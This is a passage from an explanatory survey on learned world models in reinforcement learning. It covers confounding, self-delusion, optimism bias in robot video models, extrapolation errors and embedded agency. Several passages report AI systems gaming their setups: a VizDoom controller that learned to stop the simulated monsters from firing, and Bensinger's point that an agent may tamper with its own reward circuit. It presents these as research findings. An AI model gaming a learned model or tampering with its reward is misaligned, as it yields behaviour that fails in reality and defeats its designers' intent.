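The most direct fix is to give the model the missing observation, the bear. Rezende and colleagues want to avoid this because in a realistic environment the observation is a whole image, and generating an image at every step of a rollout is slow. They study *partial models*, which neither predict nor receive everything the agent observes. Such a model can predict the recorded data accurately and still be confounded by information it leaves out, if the policy used that information to choose actions.

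Their solution relies on the fact that designers build the agent themselves. They can record any quantity that the agent computes between seeing the bear and acting. One such quantity, z, is the action that the agent intended. Suppose the agent intends to hug 90% of teddies and 10% of grizzlies, but on rare occasions ignores its intention and acts at random. The record then looks like this:

| Intended action | Share of forest visits | Average reward if it hugs | Reward if it runs |
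|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | 50% | 0.85 | 0 |
| Run | 50% | −0.35 | 0 |

When the agent intends to run, the bear is a grizzly nine times out of ten, so the few hugs in that row earn an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35. To find the value of hugging on command, we weight each row's average reward for hugging by how often that intention occurs. This gives the true value, 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25, even though the table doesn't record the kind of bear.

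The general formula is

P(r | do(a)) = Σ_z P(z) · P(r | z, a).

Statisticians call this *backdoor adjustment*, because it blocks an indirect path that connects the action to the reward through their common cause. It works here because the executed action depends only on the intention and on chance. Once we know z, the action tells us nothing more about the bear, so P(s | z, a) = P(s | z). The right-hand side then becomes

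Σ_z P(z) Σ_s P(s | z) P(r | s, a) = Σ_s P(s) P(r | s, a),

which is the quantity that the planner needed. The random actions are essential, because without them the agent would never hug after intending to run, and there would be no data for the −0.35.

The table also lets the planner consider a better option than a fixed plan, which is to hug when the intention is to hug and run when the intention is to run. This earns 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.425, which is less than the 0.6 from staying at home, so the planner correctly stays at home.

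Rezende and colleagues build the correction into a recurrent network that they call a *causal partial model*. Each step of a rollout has three parts:

- the model samples an intention, z_t ~ p(z_t | h_t);
- the policy being tested picks an action, a_t ~ ψ(a_t | h_t, z_t);
- the model updates its recurrent state, h_{t+1} = f(h_t, z_t, a_t), and predicts the reward from it.

The model therefore predicts what the old policy would have intended, while the action remains a free input. The new policy ψ can follow that intention, ignore it or do the opposite.

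Other choices of z are possible. The agent's whole internal state is the most informative, but it is large and hard to predict, and much of it may be irrelevant. The list of probabilities the policy gave to each action is smaller and often reveals a good deal about what the agent saw. The intended action suits a tree search, which has to branch on each value of z, because it has only a few possible values.

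A model that predicts every observation and feeds it back in can evaluate any policy that acts on those observations. A causal partial model can evaluate fewer policies, only those that depend on the starting state, the earlier actions and the values of z. To evaluate a policy that depends on anything else, the designer has to collect new data with it and train the model again.

### How much the correction helped

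Rezende and colleagues calculated exactly what each kind of model would learn in FuzzyBear from 500 randomly generated behaviour policies. The uncorrected model became unrealistically optimistic as the behaviour policy improved, and was too pessimistic when the policy was bad. The causal model always found a plan at least as good as the behaviour policy, and the plan always achieved its predicted value in the real game. The causal model did well even with very bad policies, because if an agent reliably hugs grizzlies, a plan can succeed by doing the opposite of what the agent intends.

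They then trained policies inside learned models of the version where the agent can stay home. In the training data, the agent went to the forest half the time and made the right choice there with probability 0.9. The policy trained in the uncorrected model earned less than 0.6 in the real game, although the model predicted more than 0.6. The policy trained in the causal model earned 0.6, as its model predicted.

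The game was designed to expose the problem, so the tests in richer environments are more informative. One used MiniPacman, a simplified Pac-Man whose ghosts move partly at random. All the models learned from games played by the same pretrained policy. Tree search earned visibly less reward with the uncorrected model than with the causal model. Search with the causal model also found a much better policy than the pretrained one.

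Another test used a 3D T-shaped maze where food appears at random on the left or the right. A trained agent usually walks to the side with the food, so an uncorrected model can learn that food lies wherever the agent turns. Its rollouts did show food too often. The causal model, which used the policy's action probabilities as z, showed food in about half of its rollouts, which is the correct rate.

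That success was temporary. As training went on and the agent's choices became nearly deterministic, the causal model also began to show too much food. The correction depends on seeing the results of actions the agent would not usually choose, and a nearly deterministic agent rarely takes them. Rezende and colleagues say that keeping some random exploration in the training data avoids this problem.

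They also tested a planner like MuZero's. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses MuZero as its example of a partial model, because it predicts from the starting state and later actions without later observations. The planner performed surprisingly well in the bear game even without the correction, partly because MuZero also estimates the value of a position before the next action. Its estimate just after "go to the forest" averages over both bears, since no hug has yet revealed which bear is there. The policy prior can also help by steering the search away from the forest if going there is not the most probable action. These features reduce the bias but don't remove it, because a longer search gives more weight to the misleading values further down the tree.

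### When observing and setting agree

A world model can lack much information about the world without being confounded. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a paper on world models for robot arms, proves that P(next state | history, action) equals P(next state | history, do(action)) if the recorded history contains everything that guided the action, apart from pure chance. This holds even if the state itself is hidden. Confounding arises only when unrecorded information also influences the behaviour policy, which chose the recorded actions.

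In the corridor from the opening section, squares 1, 2 and 4 are equally likely before the robot's first move. If the robot with the poor sensor records its own moves, the recorded success rates are accurate because it chose each command without knowing its square. EAST reaches the goal about a third of the time, and so does WEST. Now suppose the records come from the second robot, which can see its square, but the model receives only the poor sensor's readings. The second robot issues WEST only in square 4, where it reaches the goal with probability 0.9, and EAST only in squares 1 and 2, where the probabilities are 0 and 0.9. The model therefore learns 0.9 for WEST and 0.45 for EAST. A robot with the poor sensor that planned with this model would choose WEST and greatly overestimate its chance of reaching the goal.

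The problem also disappears if the behaviour policy did not depend on the hidden factor, as in the random runs that trained World Models. But Rezende and colleagues point out that an agent acting at random needs an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting parts of a complex environment. A random Minecraft player would almost never reach a diamond.

In a deterministic environment, the starting state and the actions determine everything that follows, so a later action can't reveal a chance event. Chess and Go have no chance events, and MuZero's model receives both players' moves, so the bias doesn't affect its results in those games.

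DreamerV3 is less exposed than MuZero for a different reason. Its sequence model receives the same h_t and z_t that the actor used to choose the action, so when the model trains on DreamerV3's own experience, its inputs include nearly everything that guided the choice. The match is not exact for old recordings, because earlier versions of the encoder computed the states that the actor used. This protection does not extend to recordings of people, who choose their actions based on what they themselves see and remember.

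Yang and colleagues list several remedies for such data: recording whatever extra information the demonstrator had, adding random actions, or making explicit assumptions about the hidden factor. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a transition model with a hidden variable that learns to account for both recorded behaviour and deliberate interventions. Yu constructs a family of two-action environments in which every learner limited to recordings must do badly in at least one environment, whereas a single informative trial is enough to choose correctly in all of them. A record also needs enough examples of every action. This is separate from the requirement that its actions carry no hidden information, and a record can meet either requirement while failing the other.

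### When an agent treats its own choice as evidence

Ortega and colleagues describe an error called self-delusion, which looks similar but happens at a different stage. In their prize-or-frog game, the prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. A complete model of this game includes the prize's hidden location, the expert's choice and the result.

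The world model works perfectly as a model of the expert. It gives each box a probability of one half before the expert acts, and it correctly predicts the prize with certainty after the expert opens box 1.

When the model takes the expert's place, it has no information about where the prize is. It picks a box at random, say box 1, and adds this choice to its history as though the expert had made it. The expert would open box 1 only if the prize were there, so the model predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. It would make the same prediction if it had picked box 2. If the model instead treats its choice as an intervention, the prize is still equally likely to be in either box, so the predicted probability of finding it is one half.

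Their second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model imitating this expert starts with a probability of 0.2 that machine 3 is the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing:

| | Treats its choice as the expert's | Treats its choice as an intervention |
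|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After choosing machine 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After the loss | 0.33 | 0.08 |

In the middle column, choosing machine 3 counts in its favour by a factor of six and losing counts against it by a factor of only three, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 every time it plays the machine and loses. Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds, with machine 1 as the best. When the model treated its choices as evidence, one run settled on machine 1, one on machine 2 and one on machine 3. The run that settled on machine 3 played it in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, all three runs explored more at first and ended up playing mostly machine 1.

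Ortega and colleagues say that these delusions are unrelated to confounding in observational data, although the arithmetic resembles that of FuzzyBear. In both cases, a hidden factor guided somebody's choice, and a new choice is counted as a sign of that factor. The slot-machine model includes the hidden factor, and all its probabilities are correct. The agent misuses the model by treating its own choices as evidence, and it can correct this by leaving them out. The FuzzyBear model has no variable for the bear, so a planner cannot fix the problem by using the model more carefully, and someone has to record more information or collect different data.

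An agent that learns only from recordings of an expert can have both problems at once. If the expert is available during training, the agent can act for itself and ask at each step what the expert would have done. Ortega and colleagues show that this teaches the agent to treat its past actions as interventions. With recordings alone, this method fails as soon as the agent chooses differently from the expert, because the recording doesn't show what would have followed. Switching to another recording that begins with the agent's choice doesn't help, because the prize may have been in the other box in that recording. Ortega and colleagues describe this as an open problem that remains even if the data contain every possible sequence. It matters less when the observations quickly reveal the hidden factor, for example if the agent can see into the boxes.

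### How Dreamer 4 protects its action input

Dreamer 4 uses one network for both its video predictions and its policy. Hafner and colleagues also gave the network a label for the current task, such as mining a particular material, so that the agent could follow instructions. Two design choices prevent this extra training from distorting the predicted effects of actions.

One safeguard is an attention mask. Attention lets each position in a transformer's input read information from other positions, and a mask blocks some of those connections. The mask lets information flow from the images and actions to the positions that receive the task label and produce the policy, but not back. The task can therefore influence the predicted video only by changing which actions the policy chooses. Hafner and colleagues call this crucial for avoiding "causal confusion".

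Suppose the video predictor received the label "get a diamond" as input. Many recordings with that label show a player finding a diamond, so the network could reduce its loss by predicting diamonds whenever the label is present. In an imagined rollout with that label, the agent would then find diamonds regardless of what it did with its pickaxe.

The other safeguard is to train the policy and the video predictor on different sequences. Half of the sequences in this stage are a uniform sample of the players' recordings, and the other half show a player accomplishing one of the tasks. The policy learns to copy actions only from the successful half, while the video predictor learns only from the uniform half, "to avoid optimistic generations".

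Suppose players try to jump across a lava pit, and half of them fall in and never complete the task. The jump works 50% of the time in a uniform sample of recordings, but every time in a sample of only the successful ones. A model trained on equal numbers of jumps from each sample would estimate a 75% chance of success, and an agent practising in that model would learn to jump too readily. Selecting recordings by their outcome would create this bias even if the players had jumped at random, with no hidden information guiding their choices.

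Neither the mask nor the uniform sample deals with information that the players had and the model lacks. Dreamer 4's context covers at most the last 9.6 seconds of play. A player who remembers a cave from ten minutes ago may dig straight towards it, so digging in the recordings leads to a cave more often than digging in an arbitrary direction would. The model may therefore overestimate how often digging uncovers a cave. Such errors are probably small in Minecraft because the screen shows most of what matters, but a recording of a surgeon or a driver may leave out much more.

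### The same difficulty in control engineering

Control engineers have long called this setting *closed-loop system identification*. They want a model of a machine, called the plant, but can only record it while a controller is running. Some machines would fall over or become dangerous without one.

A car's cruise control opens the throttle on climbs and closes it on descents, so the speed hardly changes. Someone who plotted throttle against speed without recording the slope would conclude that the throttle has no effect. Feedback here links the input to the output through an unmeasured disturbance, the slope. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024) calls this kind of link one of the central problems of the field.

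Dahdah and Forbes (2023) describe two approaches in *Closed-loop Koopman operator approximation*. The direct approach ignores the controller and treats its output as an exogenous input, just as a world model treats a recorded action. This biases the estimate, though the result may be acceptable if the bias is small. The indirect approach instead treats the controller's target as the input, which for the car is the speed the driver has set. The engineer first models how the car and controller respond together to a change in the target, then uses knowledge of the controller to work out how the car behaves alone.

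The indirect approach also has limits. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) finds that a target independent of the disturbances can remove the bias when the system is linear, given enough data and a suitable model, but that some of the bias remains when the system is nonlinear.

Engineers can also add a small random signal to the controller's command. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) splits the input into u = f + c, where f is the controller's reaction and c is the added signal. Because c is independent of the disturbances, any relationship between c and the later output must come from the plant. In the car example, the engineer nudges the throttle at random and measures how the speed responds. The nudges serve the same purpose as the bear agent's occasional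 random hugs, but the engineer doesn't need to know what the controller intended. Because the nudges must be small enough for the car to stay on the road, they reveal little about what would happen if the controller opened the throttle all the way.

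## Predictions for actions the agent has rarely taken

A world model trained only on small throttle inputs to a car will also return a prediction for full throttle. The network is extrapolating from the commands in its data, but nothing in the prediction marks the command as unfamiliar. This problem can arise even without confounding.

### How far MuZero's predictions reach

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) studied the problem in three games where nothing is hidden and chance plays no part. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, in which the player balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They saved copies of each agent at several points in its training.

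To measure a model's accuracy, they took a state and a sequence of h actions, carried out the actions in the real game, and fed the same actions into the model. The *value error* is

|Σ γ^k r_k − Σ γ^k u_k|,

where r_k is the real reward at step k, u_k is the predicted reward, γ is the discount factor, and both sums run over the h steps. For a whole policy, they averaged the difference over the action sequences that the policy would produce in the real game, then took the absolute value.

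The models were very accurate about their own agents' behaviour one or two steps ahead. Errors grew with the number of steps, even within the five or ten steps that the models were trained to predict.

He and colleagues then listed every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other games, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error. This held in all three games and seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' choices became more predictable and left fewer examples of other actions.

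A planner might not need accurate predictions for most of those unlikely sequences, because they are foolish, but it does need them for policies better than its current one. He et al. therefore used the model from one point in an agent's training to evaluate the agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate about the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies. If a better policy doesn't score higher in the model, searching longer in that model won't find it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for good and bad play to earn different rewards.

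In the next experiment, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior probability and replaced the learned value estimates with random rollouts, so the search had to rely on the dynamics model. This "free search" failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search using the game's true rules. When they restored the trained policy prior, search did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

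He and colleagues found that the prior saves time and also keeps the search where the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, value errors along the searched paths were smaller with the trained prior than with equal priors. The prior imitates the agent's past choices, which are the ones in the training data. MuZero's dynamics function accepts any action and assigns no probabilities to actions, but the agent plays well partly because the prior supplies them.

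He and colleagues speculate that the model may help MuZero mainly by giving it better value and policy estimates, and less by supporting search. Experiments on three small games don't show whether this is true of chess or Go. In those three games, complete MuZero agents, with their learned value estimates, played substantially better with search than without it.

### Monsters that never fire

A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward tends to pick one whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans that are all worth 0. The model's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for 900 familiar plans and 1 for 100 unfamiliar ones. The highest estimate will be about 0.3 among the familiar plans and about 2.5 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will therefore nearly always choose an unfamiliar plan and receive 0 instead of the predicted reward,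 even though the model's predictions are right on average for both kinds.

The VizDoom controller learned to exploit such errors while training to dodge fireballs inside the learned model M. Ha and Schmidhuber noticed that in some rollouts it moved in a way that kept M's monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in Doom. The controller also received M's hidden state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. M had learned from random play, so its data included many examples of every action but few of the situations that a practised player reaches.

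To prevent this, they raised M's *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly M draws the next frame. At a temperature of 1, M uses the probabilities it learned. The higher the temperature, the more often it draws unlikely outcomes. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game, where an episode lasts at most 2,100 steps and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

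| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

The controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did slightly worse in Doom than random play. At a temperature of 0.1, M never switched from "the monster waits" to "the monster fires", whatever the controller did, so the controller had no fireballs to learn to dodge. At higher temperatures, fireballs appeared and moved less predictably. A trick that needs M to respond in one exact way then fails in many rollouts, while real dodging still works in most. Too much randomness makes the imagined game too hard to learn from, and the score in Doom fell again at 1.30. Scores inside the model fell steadily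 as the temperature rose, so they could not be used to find the best setting, 1.15.

### Models that ignore the action

A model can also fail by predicting the same future whatever the agent does. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove that a record with too little variety can't rule this out. Suppose the behaviour policy always takes the same action, π(x), in situation x. For any model f(x, a), define

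h(x) = f(x, π(x)).

This new model ignores the action and fits the record exactly as well as f does. For example, if the corridor robot always issues EAST in square 2, training cannot correct a model that predicts square 3 with probability 0.9 for either command, because the record has no example of the other command in that square.

Even when the training data contains varied actions, ignoring them may add little to a model's prediction error. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AD-WM* that most of what a camera sees stays the same from one frame to the next. If the next latent state is z + δ, where δ is small, a model that always predicts "no change" has an average squared error of only ‖δ‖². A planner using this model would get the same predicted result for every plan, so it would have no basis for choosing among them.

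Qiu and colleagues compared their model, AD-WM, with an existing model, LeWorldModel, on a simulated task in which a robot arm must move a cube to a goal. In the harder version, the gripper starts away from the cube.

| | LeWorldModel | AD-WM |
|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction error (× 1,000) | 2.72 | 4.27 |
| Success, ordinary starts | 73.3% | 90.7% |
| Success, hard starts | 3.7% | 52.0% |

Each model's error is in its own latent units, so the errors are not strictly comparable, but the lower error was clearly a poor predictor of success. The planner repeatedly samples 300 plans and keeps the best 30 to guide its next samples. Whether those 30 included a nearly optimal plan was a much better predictor, correlating at 0.86 with success from hard starts across 15 trained models.

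AD-WM differs from LeWorldModel in two ways. It predicts the change in the latent state instead of the whole next state, which by itself raised hard-start success to 34.7%. It also adds networks during training that learn to infer the action from the current state and the *predicted* next state, which they can't do if the prediction doesn't depend on the action. On a real robot arm, adding both features to another model, V-JEPA 2-AC, raised pick-and-place successes from 19 to 32 out of 45 trials. Qiu and colleagues ran each model's trials in a separate block instead of randomizing the order, so changes in the setup could account for some of that gain.

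Radha and Goktas (2026), in *UWM-JEPA*, measured the use of the action inside the model itself. The part of their model that drives its predictions has the form

H(a) = H₀ + aH₁,

where H₀ works the same way for every action and H₁ carries the action's effect. After ordinary training, H₁ was only about 3% of the size of H₀. The model had learned to match a latent description of the recorded future, and it could do so almost without the action.

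They then changed the training targets. They restarted a simulator from the same state with a new, random sequence of actions, and the model had to predict the outcome. The targets for the same situation now varied with the actions, and H₁ grew to the size of H₀. The model correctly predicted which way a hidden object would be moving five steps later 77% of the time when given the correct actions and 64% when given wrong ones. A standard recurrent network trained on the same kind of targets gave the same answer to all 500 questions and scored 53%, so better targets were not enough for every network. The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

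### Robot videos that end in success

Recordings made to teach robots mostly show tasks going well. A video model trained on them may therefore show a robot placing a cup on a shelf even when the commands open the gripper halfway there. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this *optimism bias*. It alters commands from successful recordings in six ways, such as weakening the grip, releasing the object early or tilting the wrist, and checks whether each model's video shows a failure.

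Six of the 12 model configurations tested take motor commands as input. These showed a failure in only 13% to 49% of cases. After further training on successful demonstrations from one humanoid robot, the GR-1, the smaller DreamDojo model showed ordinary tasks being completed 92% of the time, up from 14%, but the share of failures it showed fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. The larger DreamDojo model showed only 12.8% of failures, both with and without the extra training.

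These figures may overstate the problem, because *MiraBench* uses basic physics to determine which altered commands should fail. Xu and colleagues applied the same kinds of alteration, from mild to severe, and ran the altered sequences in a simulator. For one group of tasks, 1,196 of 1,680 still succeeded.

Xu and colleagues therefore counted only failures that they had confirmed by running the commands. One released model, which scores each plan for expected success, gave an average of 0.601 to the 484 confirmed failures and 0.603 to matching successes, so it barely distinguished them. On a real robot arm, a video model adapted with successful demonstrations produced futures closer to success than to failure for 65 of 71 confirmed failures with a cup. That count comes from an automatic measure of image similarity, which counts more of the model's predictions as wrong than human raters do.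 On a separate set of 15 failures, the measure classed 13 predictions as successes, while most human raters saw success in eight.

Some models have this fault less than others. *Learning Transferable Dynamics Priors from Action to World Modeling* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows its model, A2World, reproducing a failed grasp when given the matching commands, but presents this as an example, not a measured rate.

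### Testing policies inside a model

A world model's optimism matters to robotics laboratories because they want to estimate a policy's success rate by running it in the model instead of on a robot. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines the aim as agreement with real outcomes, including the ranking of policies.

By that standard, recent results look good. Huang and colleagues ran policies inside A2World and found a correlation of 0.965 between success rates there and on their real robot, across eight comparisons. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.877 for a model that learned from a robot's undirected play. *RoboWorld* (2026) used 100 hours of computing on H100 chips to closely reproduce the ranking of eight policies on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials. However, the success rates measured on real robots are uncertain. *PlayWorld* ran each policy 20 times on the robot, and for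 a policy that succeeds half the time, the measured rate would typically be off by about 11 percentage points.

A high correlation can also hide a constant error, since a model that added 15 points to every policy's success rate would still correlate perfectly with the real rates. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly inflated scores on three of its four tasks, and both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were in reality. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline model inflated scores most for weak policies, because it showed failed grasps as completed ones. Further training on alternative actions cut the model's average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

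World models can also underrate policies, so subtracting a fixed amount won't correct the error. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies in a video model adapted from Wan2.2, which underrated the three best by 12 to 18 points. The paper's own model was off by no more than 7 points for any policy. *PrimeSim*, *DreamTrue* and the earlier *RoboScape* (2025), which found a correlation of 0.953, all used a conventional simulator as the standard, so their results don't include the gap between a simulator and a real robot.

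A model may have an easier task when it is given commands recorded in a real session than when the policy responds to the model's imagined images. Recorded commands can reveal that an attempt failed, because a robot that drops a cup will often reach down for it again. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which reports the highest correlation with real trials (0.983 across six policies), tested its model on recorded commands, and the policies never received the model's video.

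None of the policies in these comparisons was trained in the model that scored it, so none could have learned to exploit that model's errors. The VizDoom controllers were trained inside their model, and those that scored highest in it scored lowest in the actual game. Ranking policies trained elsewhere accurately is therefore weak evidence that a model can train a policy that works.

### Reducing the errors

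One remedy is to add failures to the training data, and the kind of failure seems to matter. Xu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 140 failures from a robot policy's own attempts and another on 140 made by altering successful demonstrations. The gap between success and failure scores grew to 0.014 with the policy's own failures and to 0.124 with the altered demonstrations. An altered demonstration begins exactly like a success, so the network can distinguish them only by the later commands, though Xu and colleagues say this may not fully explain the result.

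The full method, CureWM, trained for longer and used 242 failures made by altering demonstrations. As in the smaller comparison, the training data also included 580 altered demonstrations that still succeeded. CureWM cut the share of failures scored above 0.5 from 80% to 30% in its main run and to 38% on average over four runs. On the real arm, the number of failures predicted as successes fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30. However, the repaired model scored 38% of real successes in simulation as failures, up from 31%. On another group of tasks, both the original and the repaired model scored almost no failures as successes, but they scored nearly everything as a failure, including about 99% of the successes. The better predictions also did not improve the robot's performance. Its success rate in simulation was 96.6%, against 96.8% for a model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary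 data.

Another approach leaves the model's errors in place and discourages the planner from relying on them. Xu and colleagues mention methods that penalise uncertain predictions. In a simple version, the planner maximises r̂ − λu, where r̂ is the predicted reward, u is the estimated model error and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the example with 1,000 plans, a λ of 3 would lower the score of the best unfamiliar plan from about 2.5 to −0.5 and that of the best familiar plan from about 0.3 to 0.02, so the planner would choose a familiar one. This depends on an accurate u, which is hardest to get where data are scarce. Ha and Schmidhuber say that uncertainty estimates help but do not fully solve the problem.

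The planner can also stay close to the behaviour policy. MuZero's prior has this effect, as does the penalty that keeps Dreamer 4's behaviour close to that of the players it learned from. Both this approach and the uncertainty penalty can reject an unfamiliar action even when it is better, which limits how far the agent can improve on the behaviour in its data.

Fresh data from the real environment avoids that limit. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber recommend repeatedly running the agent, recording what happens, and retraining the model and the controller. This corrects overrated actions well, because the agent tries them and records the poor results. It is much worse at correcting underrated actions, because the agent avoids what the model predicts will fail, and the error stays in the model. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore suggest rewarding the agent for the model's prediction error, so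 that it seeks out situations the model predicts badly. In a real car, that reward would also encourage full throttle, so engineers would still have to limit where the agent explores.

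## The agent's hardware, computing time and action channel

Suppose a robot has tried every command in every situation it can reach and recorded the results. A world model fitted to those results could still leave out the computer that picks the commands, the time that computer takes to pick them, and anything that happens to a command on its way to the motors.

A world model that takes the robot's action as a free input would still include the robot's body. The gripper closes in view of the camera, so the model learns about it the same way it learns that cups fall. Rob Bensinger's essay *Solomonoff Cartesianism* describes how a machine with one outward-facing camera could discover a lot about its own casing by looking at its shadow, finding a reflective surface, or ramming a wall and examining the dent.

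The agent's decision-making machinery rarely appears in the model in this way. When Dreamer trains its policy in imagined rollouts, the same actor network supplies every action, whatever has happened earlier in the rollout. If the imagined robot drops a weight on the computer in its chest, its next command is as skilful as the one before. Events in the game likewise can't impair the decision-making of Alexei, the video game player described by Demski and Garrabrant.

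World Models and DreamerV3 predict when an episode will end, which is different from predicting the agent's own destruction. When the player dies in Doom, the computer running the controller is undamaged and starts another game. If that computer broke, it would normally stop recording data too, so the training data would contain no example of the failure.

### The anvil problem

Bensinger explores this gap with AIXI, the uncomputable agent that considers every environment a program could produce. In his story, somebody manages to build AIXI, rewards it for scientific exploration and, after some successes, lets it design its own experiments. It then drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. The programs that AIXI considers return observations and rewards forever, so it can predict what it would observe after dropping the anvil, but it can't consider the possibility that its observations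 would stop.

Bensinger argues that allowing programs that stop would not solve the problem, because they would never get enough weight. AIXI halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length, and an instruction to stop takes extra bits. If it takes 20, the program starts with about a millionth of the weight of an otherwise identical program that never stops. Both predict everything before the anvil equally well, so no earlier experience can change their relative weights.

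He also argues that showing AIXI its own hardware wouldn't help. AIXI might learn that an anvil would flatten a certain computer, but it could not represent that its own reasoning happens there, because no computable program can contain AIXI. A computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of up to l bits that run for at most t steps per action. AIXItl itself is longer than l bits and needs about t × 2^l steps per action, which is more than 10^300 for programs of 1,000 bits, so it too is missing from its own hypotheses.

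An agent could learn to avoid anvils without understanding death if some kind of experience taught it to predict a black picture and no more reward. In the comments on Bensinger's follow-up, *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), one reader imagines the agent running on several machines in different places that share their data. After losing one machine, it would find that it could no longer see or do anything in that place. Another reader, a parent, writes that only supervision has kept their children from fatal mistakes of this kind. Bensinger accepts that his criticism would be badly wrong if AIXI started without a concept of death and eventually arrived at one, but he doesn't think that would happen.

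The sceptical character in *The Problem with AIXI* suggests lowering AIXI's reward a little as it lifts the anvil or approaches a volcano. This would protect it from dangers its designers had thought of, and perhaps from others that look similar.

Bensinger's argument about program length doesn't apply to Dreamer, which can learn to predict that an episode will end but lacks examples to learn from. The standard reply is to add the missing facts to the state, such as battery charge, chip temperature, memory errors and whether the computer works at all. This requires data from machines that overheated or broke, stored somewhere that survived, such as a server that logs a whole fleet. An engineer can mark each loss as the end of all reward, and the remaining robots' models can learn what caused it. Total destruction is the easier case because the model has no later actions to predict.

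Partial damage is harder to model. Suppose a hot chip starts to corrupt the policy's calculations. A model with chip temperature in its state can predict the heat, but the rollout still takes its next action from the healthy policy. A correct rollout would need the damaged policy's actions, and chips can fail in ways that no fleet has recorded. Modeling the hardware also lets a planner consider actions that change it. Bensinger points out that an agent that understands its own reward circuit may get more reward by tampering with the circuit than by doing its task.

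### When the environment runs the policy

Orseau and Ring change the equations so that the environment can damage the agent. They call the agent of standard reinforcement learning "immortal", and its value equation shows why. In simplified notation, the value of policy π after history h is

V(π, h) = Σ_a π(a | h) Σ_o ρ(o | h, a) [γu + V(π, hao)],

where ρ is the environment, u is the reward for the latest step and γ is the weight given to that step. The same π appears on both sides, so the policy carries on unchanged whatever a and o were. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI's dualism in similar terms: its actions adapt to what it observes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

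Orseau and Ring first let the environment return a policy, π′, along with the observation:

V(π, h) = Σ_a π(a | h) Σ_{o, π′} ρ(o, π′ | h, a) [γu + V(π′, hao)].

The anvil can now have its proper effect, since π′ may be a program that does nothing. But the agent still has a private computer of unlimited power, which works out each action immediately. Their next change removes this computer. The agent becomes a stretch of the environment's memory, with contents π_t at step t, and the environment computes it along with everything else:

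V(π_1 … π_{t−1}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_1 … π_{t−1}) [γu + V(π_1 … π_t)].

This equation does not sum over actions or take an action as input at each step. Its only free input is the agent's initial program, π_1, which has a maximum length. Orseau and Ring conclude that genuine choice belongs only to whatever defines that program, such as its programmers, who are themselves part of the environment.

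One example is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square block of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and it scores 1 for each step that the heart stays intact. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart. The best initial block is the one whose heart survives longest on average. The agent may have to learn about these patterns and dodge them to survive.

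The last equation can describe any kind of damage, but it doesn't help a robot compare EAST with WEST. Orseau and Ring grant that it might be a step backward for narrow tasks, because it hides the loop of actions and observations. They also say we know far too little about ρ, which in our case is the universe. Wyeth and Hutter are not convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful account of intelligence.

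### The world moves while the agent thinks

In Orseau and Ring's final equation, the environment also determines how much computing the agent can do before the world changes. Most world models assume that the world doesn't change while the agent computes, which is true of chess without a clock but not of driving. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call this usual scheme turn-based, because the environment pauses while the agent selects an action. Researchers often satisfy the assumption by pausing the simulator, or nearly satisfy it by using a policy fast enough that the delay is negligible.

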